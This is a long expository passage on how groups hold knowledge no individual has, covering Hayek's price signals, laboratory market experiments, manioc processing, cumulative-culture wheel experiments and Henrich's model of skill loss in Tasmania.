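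Precedent is a kind of institutional memory, but it depends on people to find the old ruling, decide whether the new case resembles it closely enough, and accept its authority. A supreme court can also refuse to follow its own precedents. The legal scholar David Cohen identified eleven US Supreme Court decisions from before 2010 in which the court's answers were that a precedent was good law and that it applied, but that the court should not uphold it. These decisions are examples of the doctrinal paradox in which one of the premises is a past ruling.

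### Hayek and the price of tin

People in a market, unlike judges on a court, may produce a useful result without having a common question in mind. The classic statement of this idea is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was himself a methodological individualist. Hayek argued that economists had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. If one mind had all the facts about resources and wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But those facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people.

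Hayek was writing about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper knowing of a half-empty steamer or a manager knowing of an idle machine. A central planner could ask for statistics, but statisticians have to group things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. But that person knows very little about the rest of the economy and needs some way to fit his plans to everyone else's.

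Hayek used tin as an example. When a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise, though most of them do not know which of the two has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, as do the prices of substitutes for the substitutes. Perhaps only a handful of people know the cause, but tens of thousands use less tin without anyone ordering them to. Hayek compared prices to dials that an engineer watches. He argued that the market works this way because people's limited views of it overlap, so information can pass through many intermediaries although nobody surveys the whole.

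Hayek's argument is persuasive about why a price can be useful to someone who knows almost nothing. It doesn't establish that prices reflect everything the traders know between them, and Hayek allowed that the adjustments are probably never perfect. This is very hard to test in ordinary markets because no researcher can list what every trader knows.

### Traders with one clue each

Researchers can make such a list in a laboratory, where they hand out the knowledge themselves. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1983), an early version of an article published in 1988, reports eleven small markets. Eight or twelve people traded certificates that paid their holders a dividend at the end of the period. The dividend depended on which of three states, x, y or z, was true. If it was x, half of the traders received the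 clue "not y" and the other half "not z". No trader knew the state. Any two with different clues could have worked it out by comparing them, but traders could only make and accept offers.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how offers alone might reveal what a certificate will pay. Suppose it is equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490 francs, the experiment's play money, and will in fact pay 50. A trader with the clue "not 240" values it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. One with "not 490" values it at 145. A trader with the clue "not 50" would value it at 365 and gladly pay 300. When nobody offers more than 270, an alert trader can conclude that nobody has that clue, and therefore that the certificate will pay 50.

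Plott and Sunder tried three designs. One used a single kind of certificate that paid different dividends to different traders. This design failed, and traders achieved on average only 47% of the possible gains from trade, where 100% means that every certificate ended up with someone to whom it paid the most. In another design, dividends still differed, but there were three kinds of certificate, each of which paid only if its own state was the true one. Traders then achieved about 90% of the possible gains. The third design used one kind of certificate that paid everyone the same, so there were no gains from trade to measure, but prices came close to the true values. In one of these markets, the last time each state came up, the average prices were 50, 240 and 489 francs, when the certificates were worth 50, 240 and 490.

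In two of the markets, the same twelve people traded three kinds of certificate for nine periods and then switched to a single kind. Their average score fell from 93% to 33% in one market and from 87% to 49% in the other. They had the same sort of clues throughout, so this is good evidence that the market design made the difference. The evidence would be stronger if another group had used the two designs in the opposite order.

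Plott and Sunder suspected that the traders needed to know something about one another's motives. When dividends differ and there is only one kind of certificate, a high bid may come from someone with a revealing clue or from someone to whom the certificate pays more. With a separate certificate for each state, a person who offers to sell the y certificate has probably received the clue "not y", so a trader with the clue "not z" can conclude that the state is x. In 12 of 18 periods, the first move was an offer to sell a certificate by someone whose clue ruled out that certificate's state. Chance would have produced three or four such openings.

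For thirty years, many economists cited the experiment as evidence that markets pool information, although Plott and Sunder had claimed only that they can. Corgnet and colleagues then registered their plan and repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as many sessions. Neither design worked reliably. In one period, a certificate that should have sold for 230 francs sold for an average of 215 in the original experiment and 98 in the replication (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019, an earlier draft). Overall, prices in the replication were no closer to the value implied by the pooled information than to what traders would have paid using only their own clues.

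The team next combined the two designs, with a separate certificate for each state and the same dividends for everyone.

| Certificates | Dividends | Original experiment | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | Differ between traders | Failed | Not repeated |
| One for each state | Differ between traders | Pooled the clues | Failed |
| One kind | Same for everyone | Pooled the clues | Failed |
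| One for each state | Same for everyone | Not tried | Pooled the clues |

In all eight sessions with the combined design, prices were closer to the pooled information than to either of two rival predictions, but the average error ranged from less than one franc to 108, for certificates worth at most 525. Many real prediction markets, where people bet on elections or sales figures, have this combined design. In the published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) conclude that pooling is "fragile" and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

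These experiments also differ from the tin market in Hayek's example. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) note that most of the evidence comes from centralised markets, whereas news of a tin shortage may pass through a long chain of dealers. Users of tin also differ in their needs, as did the traders in the design that failed from the start. This undermines the belief that a price normally contains everything the traders know, but it doesn't refute Hayek's weaker claim, which required only that buyers move in the right direction.

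### Whether a price is knowledge

A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise learns that tin has become harder to get and has a reason to use less of it, but he doesn't learn that a mine has closed. Perhaps nobody knows about both the mine and all the factories that can manage with less tin, so nobody holds a belief that covers the whole adjustment, let alone understands it. The market has something more like the bakery's skill, since its members can together move tin to where people need it most, though none of them could organise this alone.

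The price is better described as a signal. Plott and Sunder's unsuccessful markets also produced prices, and in one of them the price rose slowly and then stayed at about the same level whatever the state was, so it could be right only by luck. A trader looking at the price had no easy way to tell that it had failed to combine the clues. Economists often check whether a market is working properly by looking for a mechanical trading rule that beats simply buying and holding. Plott and Sunder tried several such rules on the unsuccessful markets, and none beat buying and holding consistently.

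When a laboratory market works, the price can give each trader the knowledge that was previously spread among them. Someone who sees the price settle at 50, and has good reason to trust it, now knows what the certificate will pay. The group then no longer knows more about the state than its members do. In Hayek's tin market, the group still knows more than its members, because buyers respond to the shortage without learning what caused it.

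In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended this way of thinking to artificial intelligence in the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argued that large AI models belong with markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, an official's categories condense the circumstances of many citizens, and a large language model condenses a vast amount of human writing. All of them lose detail, but they let people use information that others have gathered. This account helps explain where a model's knowledge comes from, but it leaves open whether a model is also an agent, since a government department is also a social technology and makes decisions.

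Markets and courts differ most in what they preserve. A market can outlast all its traders if newcomers learn how to trade and the rules stay in force. But its prices are useful only while they reflect current conditions, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because conditions change. The price of tin in 1932 doesn't help anyone buying tin today. Court rulings can stay useful for much longer, and a lawyer can still win a case with one from 1932.

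## Techniques that improve without anyone understanding them

People who use tin can respond sensibly to a shortage without knowing its cause. Similarly, cooks, boatbuilders and toolmakers often learn techniques from their elders that they can carry out well but can't explain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* that many of these techniques are better than anything their users could have worked out alone. His best-known example is the preparation of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that is a staple across much of the tropics and can be poisonous.

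### Getting the cyanide out of manioc

Bitter varieties of manioc contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when an animal eats the root. These compounds protect the plant from insects, and it yields well even in poor soil. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, a teaching essay that reprints much of Henrich's chapter on the subject, describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make the roots safe. Women scrape and grate them, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The fibre and starch have to stand for two more days before anyone bakes and eats them.

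Grating breaks up cassava root much as chewing would, so some of the cyanide escapes into the air before anyone eats it. Water releases more of the cyanide and squeezing rinses it away, according to an article in The Conversation. Drying or cooking the pulp removes still more.

A Tukanoan girl who learns to prepare bitter manioc from her mother has hardly any way to discover that the full method prevents cyanide poisoning. Because the method works, she has probably never seen anyone with the condition. If she tried leaving out steps, she would find that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea. It would also save her a lot of time, since Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of the day on this work. But boiled bitter manioc still contains enough cyanide to do harm over many years, including goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. Her family would have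 eaten it thousands of times without trouble before they fell ill. Henrich calls such a procedure "causally opaque" because the people who carry it out cannot easily tell what each step is for.

The spread of manioc is a rough test of how hard the preparation method is to find. Henrich, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, recounts that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa at the beginning of the seventeenth century without the Amazonian way of preparing it. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups have developed their own effective methods, but these are spreading slowly. Maize has a similar history. The ancient Mexicans soaked it in water with burnt, ground-up seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans and Americans adopted the grain without the soaking, and people who lived on it suffered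 from the deficiency for about four centuries. These are not controlled comparisons, because diets and hardships also differed in other ways. But they suggest that intelligent people can depend on a crop for many generations without finding a method that others already have.

Like the village bakers who had never heard of yeast, the Tukanoans have the skill and know that manioc prepared this way is good to eat, but they do not understand why. One woman can carry out the whole procedure, though none of them could easily have invented it.

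### Faith or taste

Henrich argues that people keep to such a laborious method because they tend to trust tradition over their own judgement. He points to experiments in which children and adults watch someone open a puzzle box by a series of steps, some apparently pointless. They copy the pointless steps too, even after an experimenter has told them not to.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, agree that one person would struggle to invent the method, but doubt that the Tukanoans follow it on faith. The hard early steps have obvious rewards, since they make the manioc less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait has a health benefit that nobody can see. Mercier and Morin therefore asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used, whether the wait also affects the taste. Dufour replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough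 and improves its texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes bread. She described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a study of Tukanoan farming, also suggests that cooking matters a great deal, since women choose which variety to grow mainly by the food they want to make.

Mercier and Morin weaken Henrich's account of why people follow the technique, but not his claim that they don't understand it. A woman who lets the starch stand because she likes sour bread still does not know that she is protecting her children from goitre. Taste may even explain why the technique has lasted, because it gives each generation a reason to keep a step whose health benefit they cannot see. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like the bread only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by giving both kinds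 to people from other cultures.

When a technique works, people don't see the harm it prevents. A reader's comment under their article quotes Hans Rosling, who was a district doctor in Mozambique in 1981, when people there began to develop paralysis. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had ever seen what happened without it. Then the harvest failed and the government offered very high prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Rosling had to investigate to find that this had caused the paralysis. Mercier replied that the dangers of raw roots are probably easier to notice than those of skipping the final wait, the step Henrich's argument mostly depends on.

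### The ratchet

Manioc processing is an example of cumulative culture, in which people keep the improvements of earlier generations and add their own, until no one could have invented the result alone. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) call this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that can turn only one way.

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their skills do not seem to build up in this way. O'Madagain and Tomasello describe an experiment in which chimpanzees learned one solution to a problem and then watched three other chimpanzees use a different one. The observers kept to their own solution even when the new one would have brought a bigger reward, whereas human children switched. If nobody with a working method adopts a better one, progress stops once everyone has a method.

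Switching alone does not ensure improvement, because people may switch to something worse. Henrich thinks people tend to copy their healthier and more successful neighbours, often without knowing which habits made those neighbours better off. Good practices therefore spread even if nobody can explain why they work. Researchers cannot watch this happen over a thousand years, but they can recreate a very short version in a laboratory.

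### A wheel on a sloping track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known experiment of this kind, run with students in Lille. Each participant had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a track about a metre long as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit at any of twelve positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel.

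Two physical factors determine the time. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin. Each small piece of the wheel contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the centre. A balanced wheel of mass M and moment of inertia I, rolling without slipping on an axle of radius r down a slope of angle θ, accelerates at

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/Mr²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The closest position was 6.5 cm from the centre and the farthest about 37 cm, so moving a weight all the way out multiplied its contribution to I by about 33. This is a good reason to keep the weights close in.

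The other factor is the centre of mass. If the wheel is heavier at the top and on the downhill side, it tips forward and starts faster. But moving weight outwards to make the wheel lopsided also increases its moment of inertia. The best wheels balanced the two effects. One good design kept three weights near the axle and moved only the top one out.

The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. After the first person in a chain, each participant could see the last two wheels the previous person had tried, with their speeds. The researchers paid participants for their own wheels and for how well the next person did. After the five attempts, the researchers tested each participant's understanding by showing them ten pairs of wheels and asking which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

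The wheels improved considerably. On their last attempts, the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds a metre, and the fifth people averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds a metre. The fastest possible wheel would have taken a little over 23. Scores on the test hardly changed, going from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Guessing among the three answers would give an average of 3.3, so the participants knew something, but those at the end of a chain apparently knew no more than those at the beginning. The estimate of this change is not very precise, and its 95% interval includes a gain of about a quarter of a point with each successive person, or one extra correct answer over the whole chain.

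### What happened when people passed on their theories

Another 70 students did the same task, but each also wrote a short theory for the next person by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, although people at the end of the chains did slightly better on the test if they had inherited a theory.

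Most of the theories were wrong or only half right. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 18 one that mentioned neither, and six one that covered both. People who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those who had read about the centre of mass built lopsided ones. Each group then did better than people who had inherited no theory on test questions about its own factor, and worse on questions about the other.

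A half-true theory might do this by making people overlook whatever it leaves out. It might also lead them to build only one kind of wheel, so that they never see what another kind would do. The Lille team tested the second explanation by looking at participants who had inherited no theory. Those who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, and those who built only lopsided wheels showed the opposite pattern. Narrow experience therefore seems to explain much of the effect. With only two factors, the gain in understanding one roughly offset the loss in understanding the other. Many more factors matter in a bow or a boat, so understanding one better might not make up for ignoring the others.

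### The dispute over understanding

The Lille result was unwelcome to François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues, who were about to argue in print that people improve technology largely because they understand the physical world. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they describe noticing that "no difference" was never the right answer on the test. If participants assumed that all three answers were equally common, they would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time, which could have hidden some of what they knew.

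For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote two longer tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who had never worked with the wheel. They report that this time understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster. They conclude that reasoning about physical objects helps people acquire and improve techniques, and lets them get more ideas from other people's work.

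A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, everyone passed on a written theory. The researchers also asked one group to explain their reasoning aloud, and let another pass on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference. The wheels became faster in all three groups, but scores on the test of understanding rose only slightly and had no relation to speed. The written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, did improve over the first four people in a chain, and better theories went with faster wheels.

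Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They think the task shows what people do and not how they think, so it can't be used to determine how well early humans understood the tools they made. They also doubt that it resembles real toolmaking. A hunter handles bows for years, whereas some of the Gothenburg participants moved sliders on a screen and at first did not notice the real wheel in front of them.

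The written theories are probably a better guide to what people had learned than the multiple-choice test, but they also have a weakness. Someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the axle can write that this placement makes the wheel faster, and would earn marks for theory even with no idea why it was true. Better theories might therefore be a result of better wheels and not their cause.

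The Lyon result is also compatible with understanding being a by-product. If people learn about wheels by working with good ones, understanding will rise along the chain whether or not it helps anyone improve the wheel. An experiment could settle this by giving some chains a correct and complete theory at the start and comparing their progress with the rest. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later study from Osiurak's group, instead contrasts blind copying with the idea that learners use reasoning to reconstruct a good technique from incomplete information. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports evidence from brain scans that people use regions associated with reasoning about tools when they watch someone make a tool or teach toolmaking. So watching probably involves more than storing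 a sequence of movements, although activity in these regions does not show that the watcher has understood correctly.

One part of the Lille result still holds, because it doesn't depend on the disputed test. The chains that passed on theories produced fast wheels, even though only six of 56 inherited theories mentioned both factors that mattered. Participants clearly didn't need full understanding, though partial understanding may well have helped. The Lille team noted that people did not search at random. From the beginning, participants tended to place the centre of mass either in the middle or towards the top and the downhill side, which suggests a useful intuition that most of them could not have put into words. The evidence therefore supports Henrich's claim that a technique can improve beyond what its users can explain, but not the stronger claim that their reasoning contributes nothing.

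### Choosing whom to copy

People in the wheel chains could learn only from the person before them. Most people can choose their teachers, and a much larger experiment shows how much that choice can matter. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people online and divided them into 20 populations of twelve generations each. Participants had to put six pictures into a hidden order. They could compare any two pictures, which swapped places if they were the wrong way round, and they scored more for using fewer comparisons.

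Two methods became far more common than any others. Selection sort compares the first picture with each of the other five, then the second with each of the remaining four, and so on. It always works and takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbours. When two pictures swap, the user keeps comparing the one that moved left with the next picture on its left until a pair stays put, then returns to where that sweep began and moves on by one place. This takes only five comparisons if the pictures are already in order, and about eleven on average if they are in random order. But it is harder to describe and learn, because the next move depends on what has just happened.

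In ten populations, people could see how well members of the previous generation had scored and choose their teachers accordingly. In another ten, which started from the same first generations, people chose without seeing the scores. Among those who worked alone in the first generation, 16% used selection sort and 13% used gnome sort. In the last four generations, selection sort, the easier of the two, dominated nine of the ten populations without visible scores, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten with visible scores.

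This is strong evidence that organisation matters. The populations faced the same problem and began with the same discoveries, but they ended up with different techniques because they differed in what people knew about their possible teachers. The better method was still hard to learn, and 65% of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. But it survived because enough people sought out good teachers. A follow-up study found that demonstrations were more effective than written descriptions at passing on such complex methods.

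The sorting methods were less opaque than manioc processing, since people who used them could often describe what they were doing. An individual could also discover gnome sort without help, as a few people did. The experiment shows how a population can preserve a rare discovery that would otherwise be replaced by a worse method that is easier to teach.

People seem to learn much less from others' failures than from others' successes. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, asked people to design virtual arrowheads, and showed some of them only designs better than their own and others only worse ones. In the first round with these examples, people who saw better designs averaged 822 out of about 1,000, compared with 626 for those working alone. Those who saw worse designs averaged 638, not a reliable improvement,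 although they spent just as long looking at them. In computer simulations, simple rules for doing the opposite of what failed sometimes did better than working alone. People's difficulty in learning from failures may be one reason why a successful tradition so rarely includes a record of what went wrong before it.

People may learn from experience to copy those who succeed. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* shows that a simple, general process of learning from rewards can explain several such habits, including copying the majority. A child who has done well by imitating skilled people may keep imitating them without an inborn rule to do so.

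### One person with the time of four

The wheel chains don't show that a chain can do better than one person with the same total time. Five people with five attempts each have 25 in total, and one person might also have built a fast wheel in 25 attempts. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, made this comparison with 570 students and a different task. Participants combined virtual materials to invent tools, which they could use to make better tools and eventually to carve a totem pole.

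Some students worked in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and inherited the recipes the previous person had found. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days and kept their own recipes from one session to the next. The students who worked alone did much better. Practice had made them quick at rebuilding what they already knew how to make. By the fourth session, rebuilding took them about 3 minutes, which left 87% of the session for new inventions. The fourth person in a chain needed nearly 9 minutes and had only 65% left.

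The chains show cumulative culture if the term means that results improve as people build on one another's work, but not if the results must also be better than one person could achieve alone. Derex and colleagues doubt that an experiment of this length can settle the second point. The practical advantage of a tradition is that it continues after a person dies. This advantage is missing in the laboratory, where people working alone can continue after the first session.

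Each newcomer to a tradition has to spend time learning what the last person could already do, and the more there is to learn, the less time is left for adding to it. In theory, people could end up spending their whole working lives catching up. Thompson and colleagues found that groups can sometimes overcome this disadvantage. They gave some people working alone 52 attempts at the sorting task, as many as four generations had between them. These people did better than the populations that could not see scores, but worse than the populations that could. A group may therefore need a good way of choosing teachers before it can outperform a person with plenty of time.

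### When a technique comes with its reasons

Henrich's examples come mostly from people who lived in one place and used the same materials for a long time. O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that a technique without an explanation is fragile when conditions change. They imagine an apprentice who has watched adults bind an arrow with sinew just below its stone tip. The binding seems to hold the tip in place, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting on impact. If the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew, she may use a copper ring, which holds the tip well but lets the shaft split on the first shot. If she had learned what the binding was for, she would have looked for something to strengthen the shaft, such as a strip of cloth.

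Reasons can also help people choose between techniques when testing them is risky. The only test of a knot for mooring a canoe may be a storm, and a village cannot risk its canoes to find out which knot is best. Someone who explains why a knot will hold against the tide but come undone with one tug can persuade others to use it before a storm tests it. Later generations can then improve the explanation as well as the knot.

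These cases are thought experiments, and O'Madagain and Tomasello admit that nobody knows when reasons became important in human history. Their argument is convincing if the reasons are true, but people also pass on half-truths, as they did in the Lille chains. The natural explanation for processing manioc is that it removes the bitterness. Anyone who believed that this was its only purpose would feel free to boil the root and skip the other steps. A wrong theory can even lead people to abandon a remedy that works, as happened with scurvy.

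False reasons can also be harmless, or even protective. In Fiji, according to Slate Star Codex, pregnant women avoid eating sharks that contain chemicals which can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, the women said their babies might be born with sharkskin. Henrich argues that a false belief may also have helped the Naskapi, hunters in Labrador who heated the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a nearly random choice of ground may be better than going back to the last good spot. Henrich thinks the practice might not have survived if the hunters had realised that the bones could not predict anything. But the harm would come from rejecting the bones without seeing how they might have helped, since a hunter who understood the whole argument could have drawn lots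 instead.

### When nobody has the whole recipe

A community can know more than its members in two ways. Every Tukanoan woman may know the whole recipe for manioc although none of them can explain why it works. In other communities, different people know different parts of the recipe and nobody knows all of it.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe how cultural evolution has divided knowledge and mental work between sections of a population, so that thinking happens at the level of a community or network. Finkel and Lamm (2025), in *Cultural evolution beyond the individual*, call it "distributed adaptation" when a group stores the knowledge that makes a useful practice possible. They argue that researchers have focused too much on accurate copying between people, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an adaptation.

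Accurate copying is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a group to keep making something well. Suppose that in a fishing village one family knows which trees to fell and when, another shapes the hulls, a third makes rope and a fourth boils the pitch that keeps out the water. No villager could build a boat alone. Every apprentice might copy his master perfectly, but if the tree-fellers and the hull-builders stopped speaking to each other, the wrong timber would arrive and the boats would leak. The ropemakers, however, could switch to a different fibre without telling anyone, and the boats would be just as good as long as the new rope was strong enough.

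A Tukanoan woman could therefore move to another household and keep her technique, whereas separating the village trades would end boatbuilding. The Tukanoans' knowledge is also more likely to survive the loss of people. Suppose that ten people each have a 10% chance of dying before they have taught a successor, and that these chances are independent. If all ten know the whole technique, it disappears only if all of them die too soon, with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If each is the only person who knows one of ten essential parts, the probability of losing at least one part is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

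An epidemic or a shipwreck can kill many people at once, so a technique that everyone knows is less safe than it would be if deaths were independent. The village can protect itself by having two people learn each part, as the Palau's navigators did by moving from one job to the next. If a different pair learns each part, the risk of losing a part falls to about 10%, but this takes twenty people instead of ten, and a small population, as Tasmania's may have been, might not have enough people.

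## Tasmania and the loss of skills in small populations

A village can lose a craft when the only person who knows it dies before passing it on, but it can also lose one gradually, even if every expert lives long enough to teach. If most pupils end up less skilled than their teachers, the village maintains its level of skill only if it has enough pupils for at least one to become as good as the teacher or better. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) calculated how many pupils this takes, to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania seemed to have given up useful tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists disagree about how much the Tasmanians lost and whether their small population contributed to the loss.

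### What disappeared in Tasmania

People probably walked to Tasmania across a land bridge from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea began to flood the bridge, eventually leaving a strait 200 kilometres wide. As far as archaeologists can tell, nobody crossed the strait until European ships came. By then, according to Henrich, the Tasmanian toolkit consisted of about 24 items. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed fishing spears and nets.

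The best evidence that Tasmanians once had more skills comes from sites such as Rocky Cape. Seven thousand years ago, people there left one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago they left one for every fifteen, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared from the record. Fish bones are plentiful in layers from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago but disappear about 3,800 years ago. European visitors later described Tasmanians who accepted other food but refused fish with disgust.

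The visitors also saw people wearing loose wallaby skins, with grease or ochre on their bare skin, in a climate where southern mainlanders wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on old bone tools suggest that people had used some of them to make fitted clothing, so the tools and the clothes may have disappeared together.

The archaeologist Rhys Jones was wrong when he wrote in 1977 of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania. The phrase suited an old colonial picture of the Tasmanians as a people in decline. Henrich rejects it, and his explanation for the lost skills assumes that all peoples have the same mental abilities. During the same millennia, Tasmanians made smaller and finer stone tools and fetched stone from farther away. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, add that Tasmanians wove baskets, built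 waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and had many songs, dances and creation stories. British colonisation killed most Tasmanians within a few decades, but their descendants still live on the islands, and some of the women still string shell necklaces.

Even the list of losses is uncertain. Vaesen and colleagues hold that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. One archaeologist has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich replies that seal bones continue into the later layers but fish bones do not. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished, given the island's rich waters. For boomerangs, nets and most other items, the evidence is mainly a comparison with the mainland, which can't distinguish a tool the Tasmanians gave up from one that mainlanders invented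 or adopted after the sea had risen.

### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich's model describes how one skill, such as making fishhooks, is passed on in a population of N learners. Each person has a skill level z, and the average is z̄. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person, whose level is z_h. Copying is hard, so the most common result is z_h − α, where α is the usual shortfall. Learners make different mistakes and differ in luck, and β measures the spread of their results.

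The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners do much better than the rest. If the curve peaks at a, the average result is a + 0.577β, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded. The best of N learners reaches, on average, a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm, which is β ln N above the average learner.

People who copy the best person lose part of this lead. Their commonest result is α below their teacher, but the long upper tail raises their average by 0.577β. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the lead minus the loss:

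Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. Then N* is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A single learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the expert, but the best of 616 will on average match the expert. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 1.87 in each generation, whereas with 300 it falls by 0.72.

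Slightly harder skills need many more people. If α is 8 and β is still 1, the threshold rises to about 1,670. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He assumed that men and women learned different crafts, excluded children and older people, and was left with about 800 learners for a given skill. With 800 learners, a skill with an α of 7 improves slowly, by 0.26 a generation, while one with an α of 8 declines by 0.74. Isolation could therefore damage some crafts while stoneworking improved.

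Variation among learners helps to preserve a skill, even when most of the variants are mistakes. In the model, everyone copies an unusually good fishhook and nobody copies a botched one, so the mistakes do no lasting harm. If β were 2 and α still 7, 19 learners would be enough to maintain the skill.

The model could also explain why nobody brought the lost tools back. Gifted Tasmanians might have invented good fishhooks many times over the centuries. Each time, the inventor's pupils would have made slightly worse hooks, and their pupils worse ones still, until the hooks were no longer worth making. If skills had disappeared only through bad luck, as when the few people who preferred barbed spears happened to have no pupils, some would probably have returned and spread again.

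### Whether isolation was the cause

For this explanation to work, the skills that vanished must have been harder to learn than those that remained. Vaesen and colleagues argue that making bone points was not harder. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on something rough. Weaving a basket or building a bark canoe seems a good deal harder, and Tasmanians went on doing both. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming in cold water.

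Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depended on this one case. They did say that critics should consider the whole set of techniques to which a bone tool belonged. This is a fair point, since clothing may be hard to sew even though a bone awl is easy to make. But archaeologists have to infer the Tasmanians' early clothing from the tools, so nobody can examine the skill on which the argument rests.

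Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because it was a poor use of time where seals and mutton birds were plentiful, and they may have stopped making fitted clothing because they needed it less after the ice age. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees farther south and also depended on seals, birds and shellfish. The Ona and Yahgan fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, and sewed capes, leggings and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

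The Tiwi were closer to the Tasmanian pattern. About 5,500 of them lived on two tropical islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. When the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt compared the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest.

The Fuegian comparison makes it hard to believe that people on a cold coast have no use for nets or sewn clothes. It can't show that isolation made the difference, because the two places also differed in their animals, their timber and thousands of years of history. Henrich's model might explain the Tasmanian case, but the case is only weak evidence that the model is true.

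### Learning from parents and from experts

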